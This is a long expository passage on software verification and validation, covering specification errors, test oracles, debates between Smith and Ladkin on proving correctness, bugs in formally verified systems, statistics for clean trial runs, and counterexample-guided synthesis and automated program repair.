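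Comparing two separate formalisations of the same text can also reveal a doubtful specification before a user sees it. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had two copies of a language model separately formalise eligibility criteria for clinical trials, such as limits on age or test results. One copy wrote a formal specification, and the other wrote a program without seeing the first copy's thresholds. Dafny then checked the program against the specification. The two agreed on 54 (59.3%) of the 91 documents that Maji could evaluate. On another 26.4%, they set incompatible limits for the same quantity.

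A person can use such a disagreement to decide where to look. It doesn't always mean that the text is ambiguous, because Maji had told one copy to follow the literal wording and the other to infer limits that the text only implied. Agreement is even weaker evidence, since two copies of a model can misread a sentence in the same way. In an earlier version of the experiment, the program passed on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents, and the verifier rejected every mutant. Those results looked excellent, but both copies had received the same list of facts that software had extracted from the text, so they had no chance to disagree about the text itself.

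### Asking people about examples

If people judge formulas badly, developers can ask them about examples instead. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, does this while an AI model writes code. The user describes a function in ordinary language, and the model produces candidate programs and tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program and picks the test that splits the programs most evenly between passing and failing. It then shows that test to the user, who says whether the function should pass it. TiCoder can then discard the programs that don't match the user's answer.

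For the common-elements task, the user might see a test in which the inputs [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2]. If the user rejects this test, they rule out every program that keeps repeats, without reading code or writing a formula.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried the method with 15 people. Lahiri later described them as professional developers, but the study lists six participants from industry and nine from academia. Each worked on three small Python tasks:

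- Recognise a string made of two sequences of lowercase letters joined by a single underscore.
- Find the smallest whole number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0.
- Find the largest product of an increasing run of neighbouring numbers in a list.

For each task, the researchers prepared five programs, one correct and four with bugs, that were written by an AI model or taken from the benchmark. Participants had to say which program was correct, if any. They did one task with all five programs in front of them, one after approving or rejecting two tests, and one after supplying the expected outputs of two tests. The researchers varied which task went with which method.

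Participants using the plain list were right 40% of the time. Those who approved or rejected tests were right 84% of the time, a statistically significant improvement, and reported less mental effort. Those who supplied outputs were right 64% of the time, which was not a significant improvement over the plain list. Differences in time taken were not significant.

Having fewer programs to choose from accounts for little of the improvement. A participant who judged the tests correctly saw only three or four programs, which would raise the chance of guessing the right one from 20% to between 25% and 33%.

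The task with the missing number shows why approving an answer was easier than supplying one. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the right answer is 0. When the test already gave 0, every participant approved it. When they had to fill in the answer, half wrote 3, presumably because they looked for a gap inside the list. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the test had wrongly given 3, people might have approved that too, which would fit the bias towards approval that Siu and colleagues observed. After a mistaken answer, TiCoder discards every correct program.

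Each percentage comes from only one judgement per participant on short, self-contained functions. Participants could not edit the code or the description, which they would do at work. More importantly for validation, the researchers told participants what each function should do and scored their choices against reference code, so the intent was not the participants' own. The study therefore gives good reason to think people can apply a stated intent to concrete examples, but much less evidence on whether they would discover what they wanted or notice that the task itself was a mistake.

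Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder on larger sets of programming problems, using the reference code to simulate a person's replies. On one set, a GPT-4 model's first answer was correct for 67% of problems without TiCoder and for 82% after one simulated reply. The researchers treat such figures as an upper bound because a real person might misunderstand a question.

TiCoder also has a limitation that a better user would not fix. It ranks tests by how well they divide the candidate programs, so a test that all the programs pass or all fail gets the lowest score. If every program is based on the same misreading of the request, the test that would expose the error ranks last, and the user may never see it. Someone who knows the work can suggest a scenario whether or not the programs disagree.

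### What late corrections cost

Reviews, prototypes and tests of assumptions take time before there is a product to sell. People usually justify them by arguing that a mistake in the requirements becomes far more expensive the longer it stays in the system. CMU teaches students that if they build the wrong system, fixing it later will be really expensive.

The best-known evidence is in Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which used data on large projects from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) read his charts as showing that correcting a requirements error takes 40 times as much effort during acceptance testing as during requirements work. On large projects, the cost of a fix can rise a hundredfold before delivery. Many publications repeat the claim, but Menzies and colleagues traced nearly every citation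 they found to Boehm's book or his related papers. In one table that listed nine "studies", only Boehm's used real project data.

Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged when each defect entered the product, when they removed it and how long the work took. For defects that began in the requirements, the median times were:

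| When developers removed the defect | Median time |
|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 minutes |
| Design review | 10 minutes |
| Unit test | 10 minutes |
| Integration test | 33 minutes |
| System test | 24 minutes |

The times at integration and system test were roughly two to two and a half times as long as at requirements review, but the differences were not statistically significant, and no increase in the data was close to a hundredfold.

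These figures cast serious doubt on Boehm's multiplier as a general law, but they cover a particular kind of project. Every team used the Team Software Process, a method that stresses early reviews and careful records, and the median project had six people and lasted 61 days. The study includes no defects that customers found after delivery, and it gives no fix time for requirements defects found in user acceptance testing. People are most likely to discover that they have the wrong product at those two stages. Developers are unlikely to have logged a failure like Boehm's order-processing system as a defect fixed in half an hour.

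Results from elsewhere are mixed. Menzies and colleagues cite NASA data in which certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. They also cite workshop participants from Toshiba and IBM who reported that defects on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, but the raw data are not available. Boehm himself found that the cost of fixing defects rose less steeply on small projects. The penalty for fixing defects late probably depends on how large the system is and how easily its developers can change it. A team that can release a corrected web page the same afternoon may learn more from showing users a working version than from reviewing documents for another month.

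When a system's failure can kill people, the argument for validating requirements early holds even if every late correction takes only half an hour. An airline can't treat its first hundred landings as a prototype. Repair time is a poor measure of the harm a wrong requirement does, since changing the braking logic after the Warsaw crash couldn't undo the deaths. CMU cites a 2007 US National Research Council investigation that attributed only 3% of fatal software accidents to bugs in code, and most of the rest to poorly understood requirements or usability problems.

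## Checking the finished system against its specification and its purpose

Even if a team validates its requirements carefully, it still has to check the finished system against the specification and with the people who will use it.

Suppose the specification for an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, requires the pump to stay within 5% of the rate a nurse enters and to sound an alarm within two seconds if something blocks the tube. Engineers can verify that the pump meets these requirements by inspection, analysis, testing or proof. None of these methods will show whether nurses can hear the alarm on a noisy ward, because the specification doesn't mention loudness.

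### Four ways to verify a product

Inspection means examining the product or its documents without running it. An engineer might check that the alarm has a loudspeaker or read the code that triggers it. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) partly credits inspection for the quality of modern software. In the reviews he describes, programmers must give their colleagues reasons to believe the work is correct. If their colleagues aren't convinced, the programmers rework the design and present it again.

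Analysis means calculating how the product will behave. Engineers can use the speed of the motor and the width of the tube to work out how much liquid the pump should deliver. They can do this for conditions that would be dangerous to create, but any mistake in their assumptions carries over into the answer.

Testing means running the product on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the specification. Hoare advises testing at the limits of the operating range and designing more tests than anyone will have time to run. If the team picks among them at random at the last minute, programmers under pressure can't adapt the program to the tests. He accepts Dijkstra's point that tests can reveal bugs but never show that none remain. He thinks tests are valuable mainly because they check the methods behind the code, so a team that finds a bug should also find out how its methods let the bug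 through.

Programmers often just fix a bug and carry on. Hoare compares bugs to mosquitoes to explain why this works as well as it does. Some bite immediately, but more of them hardly ever bite, so programmers can swat the first kind and live comfortably with the rest. A program that has stopped failing may therefore still contain many bugs that only unusual use will trigger.

A proof covers every input the specification allows. For the pump, it could show that the program calculates a suitable motor speed for every rate a nurse might enter. Hoare, who had pioneered methods for proving programs correct, found that proof played only a small direct part in large-scale programming.

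De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that program proofs would never earn the confidence mathematicians have in theorems. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, use the result and find other ways to prove it. Even then they make mistakes. One published proof of the four-colour conjecture, about colouring maps, stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw. Program proofs are so long and tedious that hardly anybody would read them.

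Computers can now check every step of a proof, which answers much of this objection. But De Millo and colleagues open with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser that proof checking can't settle. If someone offers a precise definition to replace a vague intuition, how will they show that the two are the same?

### The test-oracle problem

A test needs an oracle, meaning that somebody must already know the right answer or have a way to recognise it. This is easy for the simple pump. If a nurse enters 12 millilitres an hour, a tester can run the pump for an hour and measure whether it delivered 12 millilitres.

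Now suppose the pump calculates the rate itself from the patient's age, weight and blood readings. For one patient it gives 12 millilitres an hour. To judge that answer, the tester needs another source for the right rate, but a hospital with a quick and reliable source might not need the program. Software engineers call this the test-oracle problem.

Engineers have several ways around this problem, but all of them can pass a faulty program. They can work out a few simple cases by hand, but the program may fail only on complicated ones. They can compare the program with an earlier version, which shows what has changed but not whether the earlier version was right. They can also have another team write a second program and look for disagreements, though both teams may make the same mistake, as Maji's two copies of a language model could misread the same sentence.

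Another approach is to check a general property of the answers. If a doctor says that a heavier patient with otherwise identical readings should never get less of the drug, a computer can test whether the program follows this rule on thousands of imaginary patients, even if no one knows the right dose for any of them. The test would not catch a program that doubled every dose, because heavier patients would still never get less.

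The problem is milder for tasks where a good answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. Anyone can check that a school timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once, even if they could not have drawn it up themselves. But the check covers only the rules that somebody thought to state, so teachers may still hate a timetable that passes.

The best oracle for a dose may be an experienced doctor, but doctors take time and may disagree with each other. A doctor who sees the program's answer before working out their own may also approve it too readily, as Siu and colleagues' participants did with formal rules.

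Proving that a system meets its specification doesn't require anyone to supply an expected answer for each input, but somebody still has to know that the specification describes the right answers for all inputs.

### Smith's argument about correctness

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith argues that computer scientists should not call these proofs "proofs of correctness". A program and its specification are both formal descriptions based on the same simplified model of the world. A proof shows that the two descriptions are compatible, which Smith calls "relative consistency". If an attempted proof fails, the specification is as likely to be at fault as the program, and engineers usually adjust both until the two match. Smith uses a program for factoring numbers to show that a program can give useless answers even after a successful proof.

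The proof also doesn't show whether the model fits the world. At Thule, the early-warning radar picked up echoes from the rising moon, which the designers' model had not accounted for. Smith sees no reason to think that a formal specification and a proof would have led anyone to consider the moon.

Smith uses the example of buying a refrigerator to argue that even careful designers can overlook cases like the moon. A buyer wants a contract precise enough to guarantee satisfaction with whatever the supplier delivers. The contract might call for an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, at most 200 watts of power and half a cubic metre of space. A cold plastic bag could meet those terms, and so could a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton or throws things at people when they open the door. A good refrigerator could also fail the contract's terms, because a hot toaster inside would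 put it outside the temperature range. People normally rely on common sense to fill such gaps.

Smith still considers proofs useful. To write one, engineers have to spell out their model, and they often discover mistakes while trying. He objects to the word "correct" because it leads people to expect that the program will do what they intended.

### Ladkin's reply

In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) says he would sleep more easily if such systems were all proven correct, disputing Smith's conclusion that people could not. He divides a computer system into requirements, physical hardware and what he calls middleware, which includes the programs. A piece of middleware is correct if it logically implies its specification, and engineers can in principle prove that it does.

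No proof can prevent hardware from breaking, but engineers can allow for hardware failure in what they prove. If P is the behaviour they want, they can prove the statement "either the hardware has failed or P". If the system then misbehaves, they know to call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. Similarly, they can prove that the system behaves as required if its human operators follow their instructions.

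No such device works for requirements, which Ladkin concedes are the logical weak point. But he argues that some requirements can be stated exactly. If someone wants a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, meaning the largest number that divides both, the requirement has an exact mathematical definition. A proof can then show that the program does what that person wanted, as long as the hardware works.

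Ladkin also disputes Smith's premise that a program always depends on a simplified model. He argues that leaving things out need not introduce error, since a report that a basket holds five eggs omits their colour and weight but is still exactly true. He adds that people can tell whether a model aircraft resembles a real one only because they can also look at the real one. They can therefore sometimes describe the real thing in a specification without using a model.

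Ladkin refutes the claim that a proof can never show that a program does what people intended, but his argument doesn't help much with the systems that worried Smith. Ladkin agrees that nobody can establish precisely whether the requirements for a missile-warning system or a drug dispenser match what the users want. Smith grants that mathematics is a special case in which the relation between model and subject is fairly unproblematic.

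Even in mathematics, a person has to choose the right problem. A proof about convex hulls did not help Jackson's user, who needed a cube. A person also has to make small decisions, such as what a program should return for the greatest common divisor of two zeros. Every whole number divides zero, so there is no greatest one in the ordinary sense. Mathematicians define the answer as 0 by convention, while a programmer might prefer an error message.

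Ladkin's treatment of operators also leaves much open. The proof guarantees nothing if an operator departs from the instructions, just as meeting the specification was not enough at Warsaw, where an assumption about landings was false. Ladkin is right that making sure operators follow their instructions is not a matter of logical rigour, but it may determine whether anyone gets hurt.

### Where verified systems failed

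Evidence can partly show how much the assumptions behind a proof matter in practice. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had written machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several computers cooperate over a network to provide one service, even if a machine crashes. IronFleet and Verdi keep copies of a service in sync. Chapar stores data and is supposed to let users see causes before their effects.

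The researchers read the code and specifications, and tested the systems with artificial network and disk faults. They found 16 bugs.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the service to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool in IronFleet could report that any program had passed if the prover crashed |
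| Connecting code | 11 | Verdi deleted its old saved data before saving the new data, so a crash in between lost both |

(The discussion of tool bugs mentions four, but Fonseca and colleagues describe only three.)

The connecting code, called the shim layer, links the proved program to the operating system and the network. It is usually a few hundred lines long, and the proofs assume it works correctly. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed a reliable network, but the servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. In one test, a duplicated update overwrote a newer one, and a user could read the reply to a request but not the request itself. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the developers' W included a false statement about the network.

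The specification bug in IronFleet led to a disagreement about intent. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to switch off its protection against repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. If a bank used such a program, a customer's payment might go through twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification omitted this protection and did not count that as a bug, because they did not understand the guarantee to include it. A proof can't settle the dispute, because it is about what users may reasonably expect.

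Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols themselves, the notoriously difficult rules by which the computers coordinate. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems that nobody had formally verified. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and each system had at least one of those 12.

They suggest that proof works here because it adds redundancy. A proved component can break a proved property only if the code contains a mistake and a matching fault in the specification or the tools hides it. IronFleet, which left the least code unproved, had no bugs in its connecting code.

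Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the unverified systems is limited, because those systems were larger, had more features and had far more users to report bugs. In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other techniques at the same cost. Fonseca and colleagues don't make that comparison, so their study can't show that proof is the best use of a team's time.

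The study by Fonseca and colleagues gives some support to both Smith and Ladkin. Nobody found anything the developers had proved to be false, but all 16 bugs were in what the proofs assumed. Engineers can test many of these assumptions. The researchers built tests for the connecting code, specifications and tools, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

### Trying the system with its users

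In an acceptance test, the customer checks a system before agreeing to take it. Hoare says one purpose of these tests is to confirm that the software on the customer's machine is the software the customer ordered. This is verification, even though the customer does it. An acceptance test becomes validation when the customer chooses tasks from real work, including awkward ones, and judges whether the result is good enough.

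An operational trial goes further by letting people use the system for their ordinary work over days or weeks, preferably with the old method at hand in case something goes wrong. A trial of the infusion pump might show that, even though the pump meets its specification, nurses can't hear the alarm, or hear it so often that they silence it without looking.

A trial can also reveal problems caused by the routines around a system. Smith describes an operator in the American missile-warning system who mistakenly loaded a training tape containing a simulated Soviet attack. When the main computer developed a problem, the one holding the tape happened to take over, and for some tense moments people thought the attack was real. Checking the warning software against its specification would probably not have revealed that danger.

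United States law requires manufacturers to validate medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) sets out the rule, which took effect on 2 February 2026. The rule requires manufacturers to follow ISO 13485:2016, an international standard whose design and development requirements include both verification and validation. NAMSA's *FDA QMSR*, a consultancy's guide to the rule, explains that inspectors assess whether both activities align with the device's identified risks and intended use.

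The FDA sorts devices into three classes, and Class III holds the riskiest. According to FDA training material, the design requirements apply to every device in Classes II and III and to a few in Class I, including devices automated with software. They also apply to devices that a manufacturer is still testing under an investigational exemption, so a company can't postpone design work until after its clinical trial.

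US regulators have required design controls since 1997, partly because of earlier recalls. According to FDA slides on the history of the rule, adequate design controls might have prevented an estimated 44% of the voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. Design controls include much besides validation, so the figure doesn't show how many recalls validation alone would have prevented.

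If the manufacturer intends the pump only for hospitals, a trial with nurses could satisfy the rule and still not reveal the difficulties a patient's relative would have using it at home.

### What a run of clean trials shows

Suppose the nurses use the pump 300 times without a failure. The pump may be very reliable, or they may have been lucky. A short calculation shows how high the pump's failure rate could plausibly be despite this record.

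If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible, statisticians often look for the p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For 300 clean trials, the 95% upper confidence bound is about 3/300, or 1 in 100. A hospital that used the pump a thousand times a day could still have about ten failures a day.

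The 95% describes the method, not the chance that the pump is safe. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100 or higher, a run of 300 trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

Stronger claims require many more trials. To bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs 3,000 trials without a failure, and for 1 in a million it needs 3 million. If each trial lasts an hour, a single pump would have to run for about 342 years without a fault to complete the 3 million. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 in 100. If engineers then repair the pump, they can't discard the failure and keep the other 299 trials, because those trials tested a different version.

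The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the pump's future use, and that someone notices every failure. Trials that all involve the same nurse and the same kind of patient are not independent samples of that use. If a pump gives too little of the drug and nobody measures the dose, the trial will be recorded as a success. The same arithmetic and conditions apply to trials of AI models.

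### Simulation and the world it leaves out

When engineers can't run millions of real trials, they often simulate them. A computer can put a simulated self-driving car through more near-collisions in a night than a test driver would meet in years, without injuring anyone.

Smith argues that simulation tests only how a program relates to its model, because programmers build the simulated world from that same model. If Thule's designers had simulated the sky without thinking of echoes from the moon, their system could have passed a million simulated nights. The 3/n rule would then give a bound of 3 in a million, but only for nights without radar echoes from the moon.

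Simulation can still provide evidence about the world. In Ladkin's example, engineers can rely on a tenth-scale model aircraft in a wind tunnel because they know that air flows over it in much the same way as over a full-sized aircraft. They also know that the ratio of size to weight may differ and that this doesn't affect the airflow. Engineers can similarly compare a computer simulation with measurements and trust it for the properties they have compared. They would still have missed the moon at Thule unless they had happened to take measurements while it was rising.

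Smith points out that people usually accept a program because it has worked reliably for some time in the setting it was made for, which requires room for mistakes. The missile defence system that the United States was planning in 1985, with an estimated ten million lines of code, left no such room because only a real attack could test it under real conditions.

### The robot on the curb ramp

Real trials also miss situations that don't arise or that nobody recognises as failures. On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a busy four-lane street at the University of Pittsburgh, where Starship Technologies was testing delivery robots. Ackerman wrote in CityLab (2019) that a robot was sitting motionless on the ramp that wheelchair users need to reach the sidewalk. It stayed there as the walk signal ended, and she was still in the street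 when the traffic light turned green. She escaped by driving her chair up the curb beside the ramp, which is painful and could have left her stuck halfway.

The university paused the tests that day, after she described the incident on Twitter (The Pitt News, *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns*, 2019). The tests resumed once Starship had changed its software, according to Fast Company, quoted in Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*.

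In *Spec bugs*, Hollander (2025) uses the incident to illustrate what he calls a spec bug, where the stated requirements fail to capture what people want. He suspects that nobody had considered that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe. He considers such bugs obvious once found, but thinks no one can list them all in advance.

This particular bug may not have been so hard to foresee, though Hollander is right that no list will be complete. Ackerman had expected a frustrating face-off with one of the robots on a narrow sidewalk before long, though she had not realised how dangerous it might be. If Starship had asked wheelchair users to go through a crossing step by step before the robots came to campus, one of the users might well have asked where a robot would wait.

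More trials of the same kind might not have helped. Suppose one crossing in 1,000 involves a wheelchair user who needs the ramp where a robot is waiting, and the robot always blocks it. The robot would have about a 74% chance of completing 300 crossings without an incident. Its overall failure rate would be only 1 in 1,000, yet it would fail every wheelchair user who needed that ramp. If the people running the trial recorded only collisions, they would count those crossings as successes.

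Hollander, whose company Foretellix sells tools for testing autonomous vehicles, recommends simulating many kinds of risk in random combinations, such as bad weather, equipment faults and people who break the rules. Software checks each run for collisions and warning signs such as near misses. When testers find a spec bug, they look for others like it. The stationary robot, for example, might lead them to ask what a stationary car would do in the path of a tsunami. Hollander also advises testing a vehicle just outside the conditions it is meant for, because a car meant to drive only in snow-free weather can still get caught in snow.

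These methods can produce combinations that no tester would have written down. But a simulator can only combine what people have put into it, and someone has to write the check that marks standing still as a failure. Hollander gives no figures for how many spec bugs the methods find, and he says that verification is never complete.

### Monitoring after release

Because trials miss things, validation has to continue once people are using the system. Hoare describes how, when a customer reports a bug in a large program, the team that maintains it adds a test for the bug to a collection that it reruns after each round of changes. If the new version fails, the team keeps the old one in use. In the United States, even medical device manufacturers that the FDA exempts from its manufacturing requirements must keep files of complaints.

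Monitoring is also necessary because the conditions of use change. Hollander cites the bridge to Malmö in Sweden, whose designers did not foresee how it would change the way people travelled. They could not have measured traffic on the bridge in a trial before it was built. Changing the product causes a similar problem. Hollander calls the explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket a "reuse bug" and recommends verifying a system again for each new version and each new setting.

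But complaints are an uneven source of evidence. Ackerman's complaint reached the university within hours because she wrote about the incident publicly, and the university responded. Another wheelchair user might have started taking a different route without telling anyone, and Starship would have recorded a successful delivery.

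## What an automated correction loop can and cannot establish

The maintenance teams that Hoare describes change a program, rerun its tests and reject the new version if it fails. A computer can do this by itself. One piece of software proposes a candidate, another checks it against a specification, and each fault the checker finds guides the next proposal. The loop stops when the checker finds no faults. It can try far more candidates than a team could, but it compares them only with the specification, which may not describe what people want.

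### How counterexample-guided synthesis works

In program synthesis, a computer writes a program from a description of what the program should do. Solar-Lezama's *Program sketching* (2012) explains counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a method that he and his colleagues introduced in 2006. The programmer writes a sketch, a program with holes in place of the difficult details, and adds assertions that the finished program must satisfy. The computer then fills the holes.

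His simplest sketch sets y to x times an unknown whole number and asserts that y equals x + x. The loop works like this:

1. Pick an input at random. Suppose it is x = 0.
2. Propose a number that satisfies the assertion for every input collected so far. With only x = 0, any number works, because 0 times anything is 0. Suppose the computer proposes 5.
3. Check the proposal on every input within a set range. The checker finds that x = 1 gives 5, where the assertion requires 2. This input is a counterexample.
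4. Add x = 1 to the collection and propose again. Now only 2 works.
5. Repeat until the checker finds no counterexample or no candidate fits the collected inputs. In the first case the loop returns the candidate, and in the second it reports that the sketch has no solution.

Here the checker finds nothing wrong with 2, so the loop returns it.

The loop is fast when a few awkward inputs rule out nearly all the wrong candidates. Solar-Lezama gives the example of removing an item from a doubly linked list, a chain in which each item points to both of its neighbours. Apart from the ordinary case, only a few situations cause trouble, such as removing the first item, the last item or the only one, and the loop finds these by itself. When it filled in a table for adding two 4-bit numbers, however, it had to go through every possible input, because each input reveals only one entry.

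Solar-Lezama also used the method on AES, a standard encryption cipher. Fast versions of AES replace much of the calculation with table lookups, which requires working out the tables' contents first. For one round of the cipher, the loop derived 32,768 bits of table entries in 655 repetitions. This took a little over an hour, more than 80% of it spent on checking.

Lecture slides by Aldrich, Le Goues and Padhye (2021) show that a checker can find a fault and also supply the right answer. Their example is a program meant to find the largest number in a list. The checker searches for a list on which the candidate program gives a wrong output, then for an output that satisfies the specification for the same list. The specification is the checker's only basis for identifying both the wrong output and the correct one.

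Solar-Lezama calls his checker a "validation procedure", but it performs verification, and only for inputs up to a bound. For most of his integer problems, it tried only the whole numbers from 0 to 8. The resulting programs also worked for larger numbers, but he had to examine them by hand to find that out.

### What the theory takes for granted

*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) describes a broader family of methods in which a learner proposes programs and sends queries to an oracle, which is usually software but can be a person. The paper defines a specification as the set of one or more programs that count as correct. The learner cannot inspect this set and learns about it only through the oracle's responses.

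What a pass establishes depends on the type of query the loop uses. A correctness query requires the oracle to either confirm that the program is correct or produce a counterexample, while a counterexample query only requires it to report whether it found one. A loop that uses counterexample queries can stop at a program that violates its specification if the violation is hard to find, so a pass from that loop is not even a complete verification.

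Jha and Seshia compare how different kinds of counterexample affect which programs a loop can find. If the learner can store everything it has seen, giving it only the smallest possible counterexamples doesn't extend the range of programs it can find, and giving it only counterexamples smaller than some correct example it has already seen reduces that range. The loop may never stop if there are infinitely many possible programs. For a finite set of programs, Jha and Seshia derive a lower bound on the number of counterexamples the loop may need.

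These results all concern whether the loop reaches a program in the specified set, and how quickly. The theory takes the set as given and assumes that the oracle answers correctly. Better counterexamples can improve the search, but they do not change the set, even when it poorly matches what people want.

### Why a pass does not establish intent

The loop's result depends only on the generator that proposes candidates, the specification that the checker applies, and chance, such as the choice of the first input. What people want can affect the result only if they build it into the generator or the specification. Suppose two people want different programs but write the same specification and use the same generator. Given the same random choices, both get the same program. If that program suits only one of them, it is wrong for the other even though it passed every check.

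In one example, Solar-Lezama asks for a formula whose value is always at least 2x + y and at most 2x + y + 2. With whole-number coefficients, three formulas qualify: 2x + y, 2x + y + 1 and 2x + y + 2. The computer returned 2x + y. Someone who wanted the highest value within the limits, but wrote only the limits, would have received the same formula.

A pass can still guarantee the right result under a certain condition. Let K be the set of candidates that the generator can propose. Let K_S be the candidates in K that meet the specification, and K_I the candidates in K that people would accept. If the checker makes no mistakes, a pass guarantees an acceptable result exactly when

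K_S ⊆ K_I

which means that every available candidate that meets the specification is acceptable.

If the condition holds, anything the loop returns is acceptable, because it returns only members of K_S. If the condition fails, at least one candidate meets the specification but is unacceptable, and the checker would pass it. The loop may still happen to find an acceptable one first.

The loop never tests this condition, because its checker compares one candidate at a time with the specification and has no access to K_I. Running the loop longer wouldn't help, because a counterexample is an input on which a candidate violates the specification, and an unacceptable candidate in K_S has no such input. Comparing the specification with a fuller description of what people want wouldn't establish that the condition holds either, since that description could also be incomplete, as Meyer noted.

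### Smith's factoring example

In Smith's example, a programmer wants to factor a number C. The specification requires numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets it, enters 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The programmer then bars the value 1, but the next version could return −1 and −14. Smith used the example to illustrate relative consistency, but it applies equally well to a correction loop.

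Suppose that C can be any whole number from 4 to 20, and that the generator has four candidates, which it tries in this order:

- (2, C/2 rounded down)
- (3, C/3 rounded down)
- (1, C)
- (−1, −C)

The loop starts with C = 14, and the checker always returns the smallest input on which a candidate fails. Under the specification A × B = C, the generator first proposes (2, C/2), which gives 2 and 7. The checker accepts C = 4 but returns C = 5, because 5/2 rounds down to 2 and 2 × 2 is 4. The generator skips (3, C/3) because it gives 3 and 4 for C = 14, and 3 × 4 is 12. It then proposes (1, C), which works for all 17 inputs, so the loop stops.

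A person who sees 1 and 14 can tell at once that this isn't what they meant. They change the specification and run the loop again.

| Specification | Candidates that meet it for every C from 4 to 20 | Result of the loop | What the person does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A × B = C | (1, C) and (−1, −C) | (1, C) | Bars the value 1 |
| A × B = C, and neither factor is 1 | (−1, −C) | (−1, −C) | Requires both factors to exceed 1 |
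| A × B = C, and both factors exceed 1 | None | No solution | Decides what should happen with primes |

In the inner loop, the computer proposes candidates and checks them against the current specification, which is verification. This loop worked without error all three times. In the outer loop, a person compares the result with what they want and changes the specification, which is validation.

The last specification fails at C = 5, because 5 is prime and so is not the product of two whole numbers greater than 1. Six of the 17 inputs are prime. One person might want the program to reject primes, another might want it to return 1 and C for primes only, and a third might want the message "prime". A loop could work towards any of these, but "A × B = C" gives no reason to prefer one. The person who wants the program has to decide, and may never have thought about primes.

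If the person excludes primes from the inputs, all four candidates still fail, because (2, C/2) fails at 9 and (3, C/3) fails at 14. The person then adds a candidate that divides by 2 if C is even and by 3 if it is odd. This works for all 11 remaining inputs, so the loop returns it. But if a user later enters 25, the program will give 3 and 8, which multiply to 24. The limit of 20 was also part of the specification, and the loop could not test whether users would stay within it.

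### Patches that passed the tests

Automatic repair systems use a correction loop to fix existing software. They start with a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails, and try changes to the code until it passes them all. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined patches from three such systems (GenProg, RSRepair and AE). GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found that its patches were correct for only two.

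| System | Patches examined | Passed the tests | Correct | Passed, but only removed functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

(A few of the patches in the last column are also correct, because removing code is sometimes the right repair.)

Most of the patches that the systems accepted did not pass the tests. For libtiff, a set of tools for image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program reported finishing normally and did not check its output. For the programming language PHP, the test script itself ran on the patched version, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success. These were failures of verification, because the checker didn't apply the tests properly.

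Of the 181 patches that actually passed, 169 were wrong. According to Qi and colleagues, this usually happened when one test exposed a fault in a feature and no other test used that feature. The system could then pass by removing the code that the test exercised, even if this damaged or disabled the feature.

Some patches did serious damage. One defect in libtiff was a faulty check for integer overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for the space that stores it. The patches for this defect removed the check, reopening a security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the machine. Other patches left programs unable to perform standard tasks such as decompressing files.

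Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali, which can only remove functionality, to find out how little a patch had to do to pass the tests. Kali produced passing patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for three, doing at least as well as each of the other systems. For two of those three defects, the developers' own repair also only deleted an "if" statement.

Better tests didn't make GenProg produce better patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the faulty test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again on the same defects. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. They added tests that exposed those too, and GenProg then produced no patches. In the factoring example, the person similarly rules out one unwanted answer after another until no candidates remain.

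The patches GenProg could generate may have included few correct ones. Qi and colleagues cite SPR, a newer repair system whose candidates include correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects. GenProg could have generated only three of those patches.

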